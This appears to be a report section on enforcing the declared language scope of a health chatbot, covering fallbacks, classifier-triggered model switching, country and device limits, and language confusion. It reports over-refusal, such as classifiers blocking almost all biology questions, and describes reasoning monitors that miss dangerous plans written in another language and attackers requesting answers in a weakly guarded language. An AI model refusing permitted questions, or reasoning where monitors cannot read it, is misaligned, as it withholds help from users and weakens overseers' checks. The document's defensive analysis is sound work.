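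Removing functions is more dependable because the deployer can do it in code. For example, the chatbot could answer Tamil messages only by choosing from 40 leaflets that Tamil-speaking doctors have approved. The model could not then invent a dose, but it could still choose the wrong leaflet, so the deployer would have to test its choices. A written instruction such as "do not give doses in Tamil" offers much less protection.

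### Fallbacks written only in a system prompt

The easiest fallback to implement is a line in the system prompt that tells the model to answer only in English, Hindi or Swahili and to give a fixed message otherwise. *OffTopicEval*, published in September 2025, tested how well models follow similar instructions that limit topics. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, gave it a reply for off-topic questions and included examples.

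Each assistant then received 50 on-topic and 3,351 off-topic questions in each of English, Chinese and Hindi. The off-topic questions came from a general knowledge test. In a harder version, a language model rewrote them to look as if they belonged to the assistant's job, without changing the underlying question. The table shows some of the English results.

| Model | On-topic questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
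|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

All 20 open models in the study did poorly overall, but the two best closed models refused at least 95% of both kinds of off-topic question. Compliance varies so much between models that a deployer cannot assume it in a safety case, and changing the model could remove the fallback even if the prompt stays the same.

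One failure can also make others more likely. After Llama-3.3 answered a disguised question as a human-resources assistant, its refusal rate for other disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. If language instructions fail in the same way, a chatbot that answers one Tamil message will probably answer later ones too.

The researchers added a reminder after each user message telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. In English, this raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, and the model still answered 98.3% of on-topic questions. In Hindi, the same reminder cut the share of on-topic questions that Mistral answered from 66.6% to 18.6%. A deployer that tested the reminder only in English could release a product that fails to answer most on-topic questions in Hindi.

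Models might follow an instruction about language better or worse than one about topics. A model might recognise Tamil script more easily than a disguised off-topic question, or it might be less likely to refuse a reasonable medical question in Tamil. The deployer can measure this by sending Tamil questions to the finished chatbot with the gate switched off.

The main fallback should be a gate, built from ordinary software, that intercepts flagged messages before the model answers. The prompt instruction is still useful for messages the gate misses. If the gate misses 10% of Tamil messages and the model fails to follow the instruction for 30% of them, 3% would get an ordinary answer, assuming the two error rates are independent. The share could be higher, because a short message that mixes Tamil and English could easily cause both safeguards to fail.

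### Passing the message to another model

Anthropic has used a fallback triggered by topic since it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, building frontier AI models, and attempts to copy Fable's abilities. According to Anthropic's system card, when a classifier flags a request in the company's apps, a less capable Claude Opus model answers it and the app shows the user which model that was. For developers who build on Fable, a flagged request fails by default with a stated reason, and they have to set up a fallback themselves. Anthropic's developer guide describes a setting that retries the request with Opus and marks the response to show that this happened.

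When Anthropic launched Fable, it argued that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. It had deliberately set the classifiers to catch too much, but reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and the company then retrained the classifier and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. It expected the change to help people who ask about symptoms or lab results, as users of a health chatbot do.

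Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on Opus after a switch, but the user can return to Fable or turn off automatic switching. If automatic switching is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation until the user edits the request or sends it to another model. Opus may also block the request.

This design would need several changes if language were the trigger:

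- **The second model.** Opus is a safer choice for dangerous biology questions partly because it is less capable in biology. A model that is less capable in Tamil would be more likely to misunderstand a symptom or give a wrong dose. The second model needs better evidence of safety in Tamil than the first.
- **The notice.** A Tamil speaker may not be able to read a notice in English, or to rewrite the message so that the gate accepts it.
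- **The people affected.** A topic classifier interrupts most people occasionally. A language gate could send every message from a Tamil speaker to the fallback, so a poor fallback would be that person's whole experience of the product.
- **The return to normal.** Staying on the second model makes sense when an earlier request was suspicious. If a family shares a phone and the next message is in Hindi, the chatbot should go back to its ordinary model.

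A system that switches to another model on certain topics still needs evidence that its safeguards work across languages. Anthropic's general tests of how Fable handles harmful requests were run with its classifiers and model switching active, but they did not include Tamil or Swahili.

Passing the message to a nurse avoids using a second model, but the deployer then has to show how quickly a Tamil-speaking nurse replies at different times of day. The average wait could be five minutes even if the wait at night is several hours.

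### Answering normally and reviewing later

Logging helps a deployer discover which undeclared languages people use, but it does little to protect the first people who use them. Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 Tamil messages in a month, 1% of the answers are dangerous, and a Tamil-speaking reviewer reads a random 1% of them. The chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers, and there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them are among the 100 answers the reviewer reads.

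The deployer could have the reviewer read every answer that mentions a drug or an emergency, but the software that selects those answers would have to work in Tamil. The deployer also has to decide how long to keep private health messages. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic for business customers of Fable 5, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false alarms. Answering and logging can't support a claim of safety for a health chatbot in an untested language, though logging is worth adding to any other fallback.

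### A message about suicide in Tamil

Suppose someone in Chennai writes in Tamil that they have counted their tablets and don't want to wake up tomorrow, and the gate correctly flags the message as out of scope. The table compares three fallbacks.

| Fallback | If it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the declared languages | The person learns that the chatbot can't help | The person can't read the message and gets nothing |
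| Translation | The person gets a supportive reply in Tamil that urges them to contact someone now | The chatbot treats the message as a sleep problem or a question about tablets |
| Fixed notice in many languages | The person sees the number of a local helpline that takes calls in Tamil | The number is wrong, or the person ignores a message that seems automatic |

The refusal contains no dangerous advice, but unlike a vehicle's minimal risk condition, which lowers the risk of a crash, it does not lower the person's risk of suicide. The person may also have lost the one place they were willing to ask for help.

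Of the three options, translation has both the best and the worst possible outcomes. People often express suicidal thoughts indirectly, and a literal translation can hide them. A safe first reply also doesn't ensure that later replies will be safe. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 without a system prompt, the model responded safely to 99.3% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but handled only 58% of longer conversations appropriately. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat product, it handled 96% of the longer conversations appropriately. Both figures for longer conversations have wide margins of error. The chatbot would also need two translations for every exchange, one for the user's message and one for the reply. If each translation had an independent 95% chance of preserving the important meaning, the chance that all ten translations in five exchanges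 would preserve it is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

Everyone outside the scope receives the fixed notice, so sending it doesn't depend on software recognising that a message is about suicide. Native speakers can check its few sentences before launch, so the deployer can offer it in many more languages than the chatbot supports. It could read: "This service can't answer in your language. If you or someone near you is in danger, call this number now."

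The chatbot should take the helpline number from a list that the deployer's staff maintain. Anthropic warns that its model may still refer people with eating disorders to a helpline that has closed, and has put a different one in its chat product's system prompt. Staff should call each number regularly, check which languages the helpline answers in and at what hours, and match the number to the user's country. A spoken notice has to be shorter than a written one. At eight seconds per language, a recording in 12 languages would last 96 seconds, so the chatbot should play the most likely language first.

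For this message, the deployer should show the notice immediately, then translate the message to look for signs of danger. If the translation suggests suicide, the chatbot can alert a counsellor who speaks Tamil. The notice should stay up whatever the translation shows, so that the person still has the helpline number if the translation misses the danger.

The deployer can support a modest claim about this design, such as "every flagged message receives a notice that native speakers have checked, with a helpline number that staff called this month", but it can't claim that the person will call. The notice also doesn't help someone whose message the gate misclassifies as Hindi, so the number should stay on the screen throughout every conversation.

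## Do limits on countries and language settings enforce the scope?

Companies often launch an AI assistant in a few countries and languages and add others later. Most of these limits depend on a person's account, location or phone settings, not on the language of each message, so they don't stop people from writing in a language outside the declared scope. If the health chatbot were available only in India, with menus in English and Hindi, someone in Chennai could still write to it in Tamil.

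### What each limit blocks

| Limit | What it blocks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Country of account | People who registered elsewhere | Any language that registered users write, often even when they travel |
| Network address | Connections that appear to come from other countries | Any language people use inside the country, and people abroad who route their connection through it |
| App-store region | New downloads from other countries' stores | Copies people already have, and any web version |
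| Interface language | Usually nothing, because it only changes the menus | Any language typed into the message box |
| Device language | People who keep their phone in an unlisted language | Unlisted languages typed on a phone set to a listed one |
| Licence terms | Companies and people who may not build with the model | Every message sent to a product that someone else built |
| Language of the message | Messages that a language gate flags | Messages that the gate mislabels |

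A country limit helps enforce part of the chatbot's scope statement. The statement covers English as people use it in India, Kenya and Tanzania. The fallback relies on a list of local helplines, so keeping out people in other countries avoids sending them a number that doesn't work there. But country is a poor proxy for language. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and a Nigerian nurse working in Nairobi would pass a country check while writing a variety of English that nobody had tested.

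Settings can also help the language gate identify the language of a short first message, when there is no conversation history. If the menus are set to Hindi, the gate can first assume that an ambiguous word is Hindi. It should give up that assumption easily, because families share phones and the person writing may not be the one who chose the menu language.

### Apple's device-language rule

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features built into Apple's devices, for tasks such as rewriting text and summarising notifications. Apple requires users to set the device and its voice assistant, Siri, to the same supported language. The 16 supported languages do not include Hindi or Swahili.

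This rule can shut out people who would have used only languages on the list. In *Apple Intelligence language*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user whose iPhone is set to Catalan and who talks to Siri in Spanish reports that the features switch off. A developer adds that apps on such a phone can't use Apple's on-device model, even for prompts in English or Spanish.

The rule has also let an unlisted language through. When the first user changed the phone from Spanish to Catalan, the features stayed on, handled a question in Catalan, and only then switched off. Apple may have since fixed this bug, but it suggests that the model could already understand some Catalan and that only a setting blocked its use.

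People can change their device's language setting. The technology site tbreak (2026) tells readers in the United Arab Emirates that Apple Intelligence doesn't support Arabic but works there on a device set to English. Cult of Mac explains how to get Siri AI, Apple's new version of its assistant, by setting the phone's main language to English and keeping a keyboard for another language. Neither site tested how the features handle the other language. A woman in Mombasa who keeps her phone in English meets Apple's language requirement, whatever language she types in.

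Apple also has a check outside the settings menu. App developers who use the on-device model can get the error "An unsupported language or locale was used", as one reported in a forum thread titled *Erorr* [sic]. An Apple engineer replied that the model supports the same languages as Apple Intelligence.

Within that list, users can switch freely. *Supported Languages and Internationalization*, a chapter of a guide for app developers, shows one session answering questions in nine languages in turn. It also warns that sentences mixing languages can cause false alarms early in a session. If someone writes in English about buying "pain", the French word for bread, the safety system may treat the message as being about drugs. A deployer that tested each language setting separately would miss these false alarms.

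### Four launches compared

The table compares Google's chatbot Bard, Apple Intelligence, Siri AI and Alexa+, Amazon's new assistant based on large language models.

| Product | At launch | Expansion | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | March 2023: English, in the US and UK | May 2023: English in over 180 countries, plus Japanese and Korean. July 2023: over 40 languages, and the EU | Google renamed it Gemini in 2024 |
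| Apple Intelligence | October 2024: US English, in most regions | December 2024: other regional kinds of English. March 2025: eight more languages, and iPhones in the EU. Autumn 2025: seven more languages | 16 languages, but not in mainland China |
| Siri AI | September 2026: English, but not on iPhones in the EU and not in China | Apple announced French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October 2026 | Still a beta version in autumn 2026 |
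| Alexa+ | March 2025: early access in the US | November 2025: Canada. January 2026: Mexico. March to June 2026: seven countries in Europe and South America. August to October 2026: Australia, India and Japan | 13 countries, with more than ten others planned for 2027 |

Google presented Bard's first launch as an experiment. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) wrote that the next critical step in improving Bard was to get feedback from more people. Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to help keep Bard on topic. Seven weeks later, Google opened Bard to most of the world. In *What's ahead for Bard*, Hsiao (2023) promised to maintain standards for "quality and local nuances" and follow Google's AI Principles. Neither announcement included safety results for any language.

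Bard did not launch in the EU until July. According to SHOOTonline, Ireland's data protection regulator sent Google a detailed list of questions, and Google paused the launch and changed Bard's transparency and user controls. Those changes concerned privacy, not how Bard handled dangerous questions in German or Hindi. Google also limited image input by language. According to *Bard’s latest update*, users could share chats in over 40 languages but could add images to their prompts only in US English.

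Apple (2024) gave no reason for starting Apple Intelligence in US English, and Apple (2025) gave none for choosing the next eight languages. MacRumors' *iOS 26.1 Adds New Apple Intelligence Languages and Expands AirPods Live Translation* (2025) lists the later additions, including Danish, Dutch, Turkish and Vietnamese.

Apple's list of languages and its list of countries don't match. Apple Intelligence supports simplified Chinese, but Apple doesn't offer it in mainland China, where most readers of simplified Chinese live. It doesn't work on devices bought there. On devices bought elsewhere, it stops working only if the owner is in mainland China and has an account registered there. A visitor with a phone bought in Kenya and a Kenyan account can therefore use it in simplified Chinese in Beijing. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) attributes China's exclusion from the newest features to regulatory requirements.

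In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large technology platforms. Apple says the law would force it to give rival assistants deep access to iPhones without essential protections, and that the European Commission rejected every solution Apple proposed, including a plan to launch Siri AI while phasing in safer access for rivals over 18 months.

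Apple announced Siri AI for Macs and Vision Pro headsets in the EU. Under this plan, someone in Paris could use it in English on a Mac but not on an iPhone, so language doesn't explain the difference. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* lists the next five languages but gives no reason for choosing them.

A company's stated reason may also be incomplete. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU only in March 2025, on the same day it gained its first languages other than English. Pixel Envy's *New Apple Intelligence Features and Languages* casts doubt on regulation as the cause of the delay, since Apple seemed to need the time to train its models in European languages.

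Apple's account limits have worked unpredictably. During testing in 2024, people in the EU could get Apple Intelligence by signing in with a US App Store account, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Not Device Region Locked to US in Latest Betas* (2024). But in the forum thread *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, a Vision Pro user reports that people with French accounts couldn't get Siri AI even with the headset's language set to English and its region set to the US. A deployer that relies on several limits should therefore test them together, on real devices and accounts.

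Amazon expanded Alexa+ country by country, and each country could include people whose language it did not yet support. Thurrott's *Alexa+ Launches in Early Access in Canada* describes the November 2025 version as conversing in English, although French is also an official language there. Amazon (2025) announced the French version in an update nearly seven months later. It added French because of demand, as people in Canada had interacted with the older Alexa in French more than 450 million times in a year. They can now set a device to both languages and switch between them within a conversation.

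For the other launches, Amazon (2026) stresses local language and culture. In Japan, for example, "daijōbu" can mean "I'm fine", "yes, please" or "no, thank you". A health chatbot that asked a caller whether to send an ambulance would need to tell these meanings apart, so some work on local language also improves safety. But Amazon describes this work as making Alexa+ feel local and reports no safety results.

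Language settings can have more effect in a voice product, where they may determine which speech-recognition software handles the recording. They still may not block an undeclared language, because a transcriber set to one language can hide that the caller is speaking another.

### Meta's licence in the EU

Meta lets other companies download its Llama models and build on them under a licence. It withholds the multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the EU. According to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold*, Meta attributed the Llama 4 restriction to "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act.

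The exclusion depends on where a developer is based, and people in the EU may still use the finished products. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how this works in particular cases:

| Who | May they use the multimodal models? |
|---|---|
| A company based in the EU | No |
| A company based outside the EU, with customers in the EU | Yes, and it may distribute its product there |
| The same company's developers in an EU office | Yes, for the company's work |
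| An EU resident who works for a non-EU company | Yes at work, but not for personal projects |
| An EU company affiliated with a non-EU one | No, and it may not take part in development or distribution |
| An EU resident using somebody else's product | Yes, as an end user |

A company in Nairobi could therefore build the health chatbot on Llama 4 and offer it in Berlin, but a German company could not build the same chatbot for Nairobi. Users in Berlin would send the same messages and photographs whichever company built it. The exclusion also applies to the whole model, so a German developer could not avoid it by accepting only typed text.

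The licence does not limit the model to a list of languages either. Meta lists the languages each model supports but allows developers to train Llama further for others. The EU exclusion may reduce Meta's legal risk, but a safety case could not cite it as evidence that a product rejects undeclared languages or images.

### The case for limited launches

A limited launch can still make a product safer by reducing the number of people it could harm. Suppose the chatbot would receive a million messages a month if it were open to the whole world. Of these, 400,000 would come from India, Kenya and Tanzania, with 10% in undeclared languages. The other 600,000 would come from elsewhere, with 60% in undeclared languages.

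- Out-of-scope messages with a worldwide launch: 40,000 + 360,000 = 400,000
- Out-of-scope messages with a launch in the three countries: 40,000

The country limit removes 90% of the out-of-scope messages, but one message in ten is still out of scope. A language gate that catches 90% of out-of-scope messages would miss 4,000 a month, compared with 40,000 after a worldwide launch. The two measures therefore work well together. The country limit also lets the deployer hire nurses and check helplines for three countries instead of 200.

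Limiting access does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can get an account or a connection in a launch country and then write in any language.

A slow expansion also gives the deployer time to find problems. If a dangerous failure happens once in 10,000 conversations, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the first 10,000 and a 95% chance in the first 30,000, though someone still has to notice it. Months of experience in English would add little evidence about the failure rate in Swahili. If only 1% of those 30,000 conversations are in Swahili, reviewers could read all 300, find no failure, and still conclude from the 3/n rule only that the Swahili failure rate is below about 1%.

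### Did safety results determine the order?

Apple provides the best evidence that safety work accompanied an expansion. In an overview of its models, Apple (2025) says it assessed the models and each feature before deployment. For new languages, it trained its guard models on examples in each language. It also extended its test sets with machine translation and artificial examples, which native speakers refined. People then tried to provoke failures specific to each locale (a combination of language and region). A year later, Apple described similar work for its third generation of models.

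That is more than Google or Amazon reported in their launch announcements, but neither of Apple's overviews gives safety results by language. Apple also doesn't say what result a language needs before release, or name any language it held back because of a poor result. Its published comparisons between groups of languages are about quality. For example, graders checked whether the model used "football" rather than "soccer" for a British user.

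It is hard to infer why a language is delayed, and Hindi is an example. In 2026, Apple included Hindi, Arabic and eight other languages in its quality tests and called them "supported", yet Apple Intelligence is not available in any of the ten. Apple may be waiting for safety results or speech software, or delaying for a commercial reason.

The chatbot's deployer could make its own reason clear by setting the conditions for each new language in advance. For example, the safety case might state that the chatbot will open to Tamil only after 300 clean tests written by Tamil speakers for each of the three most serious harms, and a test of the gate's new settings. It should then record the results and the date of the decision, including any decision to wait. Until the conditions for Tamil are met, the gate has to send Tamil messages to the fallback, even when they come from India.

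## What happens when the model answers in a language nobody chose?

A model can answer in Tamil even when the user's message is in English and passes every language check. Researchers call it "language confusion" when a model answers wholly or partly in a language the user did not ask for. So far, the health chatbot's scope statement limits only its inputs. If the guard model that checks answers does not cover Tamil, a Tamil answer with the wrong dose could reach a user, even though the deployer had declared and tested that user's language.

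An answer in the wrong declared language causes a different problem. If a Swahili speaker gets an answer in English, the guard can check it properly, but the person may misread it. The deployer should count these two errors separately, because only the answer in Tamil is outside the declared scope.

### How researchers measure it

Most later measures derive from the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. Its 7,100 prompts cover 15 languages, including Hindi but not Swahili. In the same-language part, the user expects an answer in the language of the prompt. In the cross-language part, an English prompt asks for an answer in another language.

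The line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate is the share of those passing answers that contain no stray foreign words. Suppose a model is supposed to answer ten questions in Hindi. One answer is entirely in English, another contains one English line, and two of the other eight contain a stray English word. The line-level pass rate is 80% (8 of 10), and the word-level pass rate is 75% (6 of 8).

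- Line-level pass rate: 8/10 = 80%
- Word-level pass rate: 6/8 = 75%

Only six of the ten answers (60%) are free of errors, which neither rate shows by itself.

Both tests have gaps that matter for a health chatbot. The line test skips lines of four words or fewer, such as "Take ten tablets now". For languages written in Latin letters, the word test checks only for characters from other scripts, so it would miss an English word in a Swahili answer.

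The table shows line-level pass rates for some of the models of 2024.

| Model | Same language, average | Same language, Hindi | Cross-language, average | Cross-language, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 23.0% | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 81.4% | 95.6% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 19.0% | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 99.0% | 92.4% | 91.9% |

Llama 3 often answered in English whatever language the user wrote in, but Llama 3.1 almost never did so when tested on replying in the user's language. Long, complicated prompts remained difficult. GPT-4o passed 82.1% of the time on these prompts when the answer had to be in a different language from the prompt.

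### Newer models

By 2025, leading models rarely slipped into another language partway through an answer. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They chose sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters and counted a translation as confused if it had even one character from the wrong script.

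| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Mixed-language messages cause far more errors. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) wrote English questions containing a few Korean words, and native speakers agreed the answers should be in English. GPT-5.1 answered in English only 24.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 21.7%. With English questions containing Chinese words, GPT-5.1's rate was 8.8%. All five models in the study almost always used the right language when the prompt named it, so they were able to write in that language but often failed to infer that the user expected it.

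The models relied on superficial cues, answering in Korean more often when more of the message was in Korean letters or when its last word was Korean. The bias against English also appeared with Indonesian, which uses Latin letters. The language gate often misses English messages that contain a few Tamil words. If the bias extends to Tamil, such a message could get through and be answered in Tamil.

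Even irrelevant text can change the language of an answer. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put a Hindi sentence before each of 500 English trivia questions, telling the model to ignore that sentence. Llama-3.1-8B used Devanagari in 58% of its answers, while four other small models did so in 1.2% or fewer. Most of the switched answers that had been correct without the Hindi sentence were still correct, but an English-only automatic scorer marked them wrong. A health chatbot might face the same conditions when a user pastes part of a Hindi leaflet and asks about it in English.

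### Why it happens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every possible token, including tokens from several languages, and converts the scores into probabilities. One token in the wrong language can lead the rest of the answer into that language.

Marchisio and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B in six languages, including Hindi, before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Its average line-level pass rate fell from 94.7% to 12.1%. To test whether English-heavy tuning was the cause, they trained another model, Command R, on English instructions alone, and its rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%.

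A high temperature can make the model slip into another language, because temperature controls how randomly it picks tokens. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose a Hindi token scores 2 and an English one scores 0, with no other candidates. The model picks the English token 0.13% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, and 12% of the time at a temperature of 1. If an answer contains ten such choices, the chance of at least one English token is about 1% at the lower temperature and 72% at the higher one.

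Marchisio and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in Command R, whose word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% at temperature 0 to 86.5% at temperature 1. They also found that, at nine points where its Chinese answers switched to English, the model had an average of 3.6 likely tokens to sample from, compared with 1.6 elsewhere.

**An advantage for common languages.** Lowering the temperature cannot help when the wrong token has the highest score. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that this was true at 57% of the points where Qwen3-8B slipped, although a token in the right language was nearly always among the top three. Part of the reason is how the model calculates scores. It represents its current state and each token as lists of numbers, called vectors, and a token's score is

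score = length of state vector × length of token vector × similarity of direction

Tokens from languages with a lot of training text tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a Hindi token and an English token match the state equally well, but the English vector is 20% longer. If the Hindi token scores 5, the English one scores 6, which makes it 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1. Vector length does not explain confusion between English and Chinese, since tokens from both tend to have long vectors.

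### Reasoning in a different language

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps may be in a different language from the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes R1-Zero, an early version of R1 that it trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning.

For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for consistency:

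language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 180 of the 200 words in the model's reasoning about a Chinese question were Chinese, the reward would be 0.9. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model. Without the reward, the model's reasoning mixed languages more and more during training, but with it the language stayed consistent. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. R1 could still reason and answer in English when a user wrote in a language other than English or Chinese.

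Some deployers use a monitor, usually another model, to read the reasoning for signs of danger. The monitor then needs its own list of tested languages. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous plans written in English and 40% of those in Chinese. If a fifth of the dangerous plans are in Chinese, it catches 80% overall. A deployer that measured it only on English reasoning would overstate the protection the monitor provides.

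It might be better for the model to reason in English when the question is in Swahili, because an English monitor can read the reasoning and the model may reason less well in a language with little training text. But checking the English reasoning does not check the Swahili answer. For example, the reasoning may contain the correct dose of a drug while the answer contains a wrong one, so the deployer still needs a guard that works in Swahili.

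### Remedies

Naming the language in the prompt usually works better than giving the model a rule for choosing it. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) tested the older Llama 3 8B on news summaries. Naming Hindi in the prompt cut the share of summaries in the wrong language from 98.5% to 0.4%, and naming Korean cut it from 99.6% to 27.3%.

Oh and colleagues wrote a system prompt explaining which language to use when answering mixed-language messages. It raised the share of correct choices from 21.7% to 96.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 24.4% to 41.5% for GPT-5.1, and lowered it from 75.2% to 26.0% for Qwen 2.5. The chatbot's deployer could avoid relying on such a rule, because the language gate has already labelled the message and ordinary software can use that label to add an instruction such as "Answer in Swahili". If the gate mistakes a Tamil message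 for Hindi, the answer should at least be in a language the guard covers.

Adding other languages to the training data can largely reverse the effect of English-heavy tuning. Command R's line-level pass rate rose to 98.3% when 10% of its instruction data was in other languages. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly perfect rates for a version of Llama 3 8B tuned in several languages.

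Tuning can damage a model's other abilities. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four small models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. DPO and ORPO are forms of preference training, which teaches the model to favour an answer in the right language over a mixed one. TLPO finds the first token in the wrong language and adjusts the probabilities of the most likely tokens at that point.

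| Method | Answers free of confusion | Accuracy on general tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 96.7% | 58.4% |
| Tuning on example answers | 99.1% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% |

For a health chatbot, losing nearly eight points of accuracy could do more harm than the language confusion that retraining prevents. Choo and colleagues also warn that TLPO does not make the content of an answer safer. A deployer that retrains the model to correct its output language therefore has to repeat the tests for dangerous requests and medical accuracy.

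Preference training can also teach a model to choose the right language for mixed messages. Oh and colleagues used 1,079 pairs of English–Korean examples to train OLMo 3.1, an open model. Its rate of correct choices rose from 57.4% to 66.3% for English questions with Korean words, and from 32.5% to 49.1% for English questions with Chinese words, which were not in the training data. The trained model still often answered in the wrong language.

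**Limiting tokens.** Software can also change the scores just before the model picks a token. Ukarapol and colleagues add a constant, α, to the score of every token in the target language's script. This multiplies the odds of picking such a token by e^α at a temperature of 1. If Hindi tokens together have a 40% chance and α is 3, their chance rises to

(0.4 × e³) / (0.4 × e³ + 0.6) ≈ 93%

In Korean, this reduced the share of summaries in the wrong language from 27.3% with the instruction alone to 10.4%. The method is less effective for languages written in Latin letters because it identifies tokens by their script.

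Zhang, Huang and colleagues built the Language Confusion Gate, which intervenes only when necessary. A small network uses the model's internal state to predict which groups of tokens (Chinese and Japanese, Latin letters, symbols, and all other scripts) are acceptable next, and the gate blocks the unacceptable tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the gate cut the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1% and the share with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%, with no loss of translation quality. A prompt that explained language confusion lowered the share with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only to 4.2%.

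The gate also reduces some legitimate mixing. Among sentences whose reference translations contained Latin letters, the share that Qwen3-8B translated using Latin letters fell from 46% to 26%.

This gate would do little to enforce the chatbot's scope. English, Swahili and romanised Hindi are all in the Latin group, so the gate cannot tell them apart. Tamil and Devanagari are both in the group for other scripts, which the gate never blocks. A deployer that runs its own model could instead block every token that contains a Tamil character or part of one. This would keep Tamil script out of the model's answers, but not Tamil written in Latin letters.

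### The output clause

The chatbot's scope statement needs a ninth line, for output. The wording below is one possibility.

| Case | What the model may write |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | The language and script of the latest message. For a mixed message, the declared language that supplies its grammar |
| English terms | Drug names, units and common medical words, in any answer |
| Quotation | Words from the user or a source in a declared language, with an explanation in the language of the answer |
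| Translation request | Translations among English, Hindi and Swahili only |
| Reasoning | English, which the monitor reads and the user does not see |

The fixed emergency notice in Tamil is exempt, because native speakers have checked it and the model does not write it.

The clause allows English terms because banning them would reject too many normal answers. In tests by Choo and colleagues, the same models passed 96.7% of the time when English words were allowed and 63.3% when any English counted as an error.

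A safety case needs to cover translation requests separately from language confusion because they can produce an undeclared language more reliably. Someone may ask in English for advice in Tamil to read to a parent, and an attacker may make the same request because the guard is weak in Tamil. Both messages pass the language gate because they are in English, and models usually answer in the language a user explicitly requests. The deployer therefore has to check the language of the answer as well as that of the message.

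That check should run before the user sees any text. If it finds an undeclared language, the chatbot can retry once with the language named in the prompt, and use its fallback if that fails. Many chatbots display an answer as the model writes it, so the deployer would have to hold back each sentence until the check finishes.

The deployer can test the clause with several kinds of message, at the temperature the product uses:

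- Ordinary questions in each declared form of input.
- English questions with a few Hindi or Tamil words, including some at the end.
- English questions that follow a pasted paragraph of Hindi or Tamil.
- Requests to translate or reply in Tamil, both at the start of a conversation and after several exchanges.

The language gate should stop some of these messages, so the deployer should run the tests both with it and without it.

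Scoring has to allow for answers that rightly contain two languages, such as an English introduction followed by a Hindi translation. Oh and colleagues had a model separate the introduction from the requested text, then checked the language of only the requested text. They found five errors in 652 cases. The chatbot's deployer could use the same method for translations and quotations, but should also check the introduction, since any part of the answer could contain an undeclared language.

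For each kind of message, the deployer can use the 3/n rule to bound how often answers contain an undeclared language. The deployer should report that rate separately from the share of answers in the wrong declared language. If English and Swahili are both declared, a chatbot that always replied in English would never use an undeclared language, but it would answer every Swahili question in the wrong one.

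## Who must test the languages the model's developer left out?

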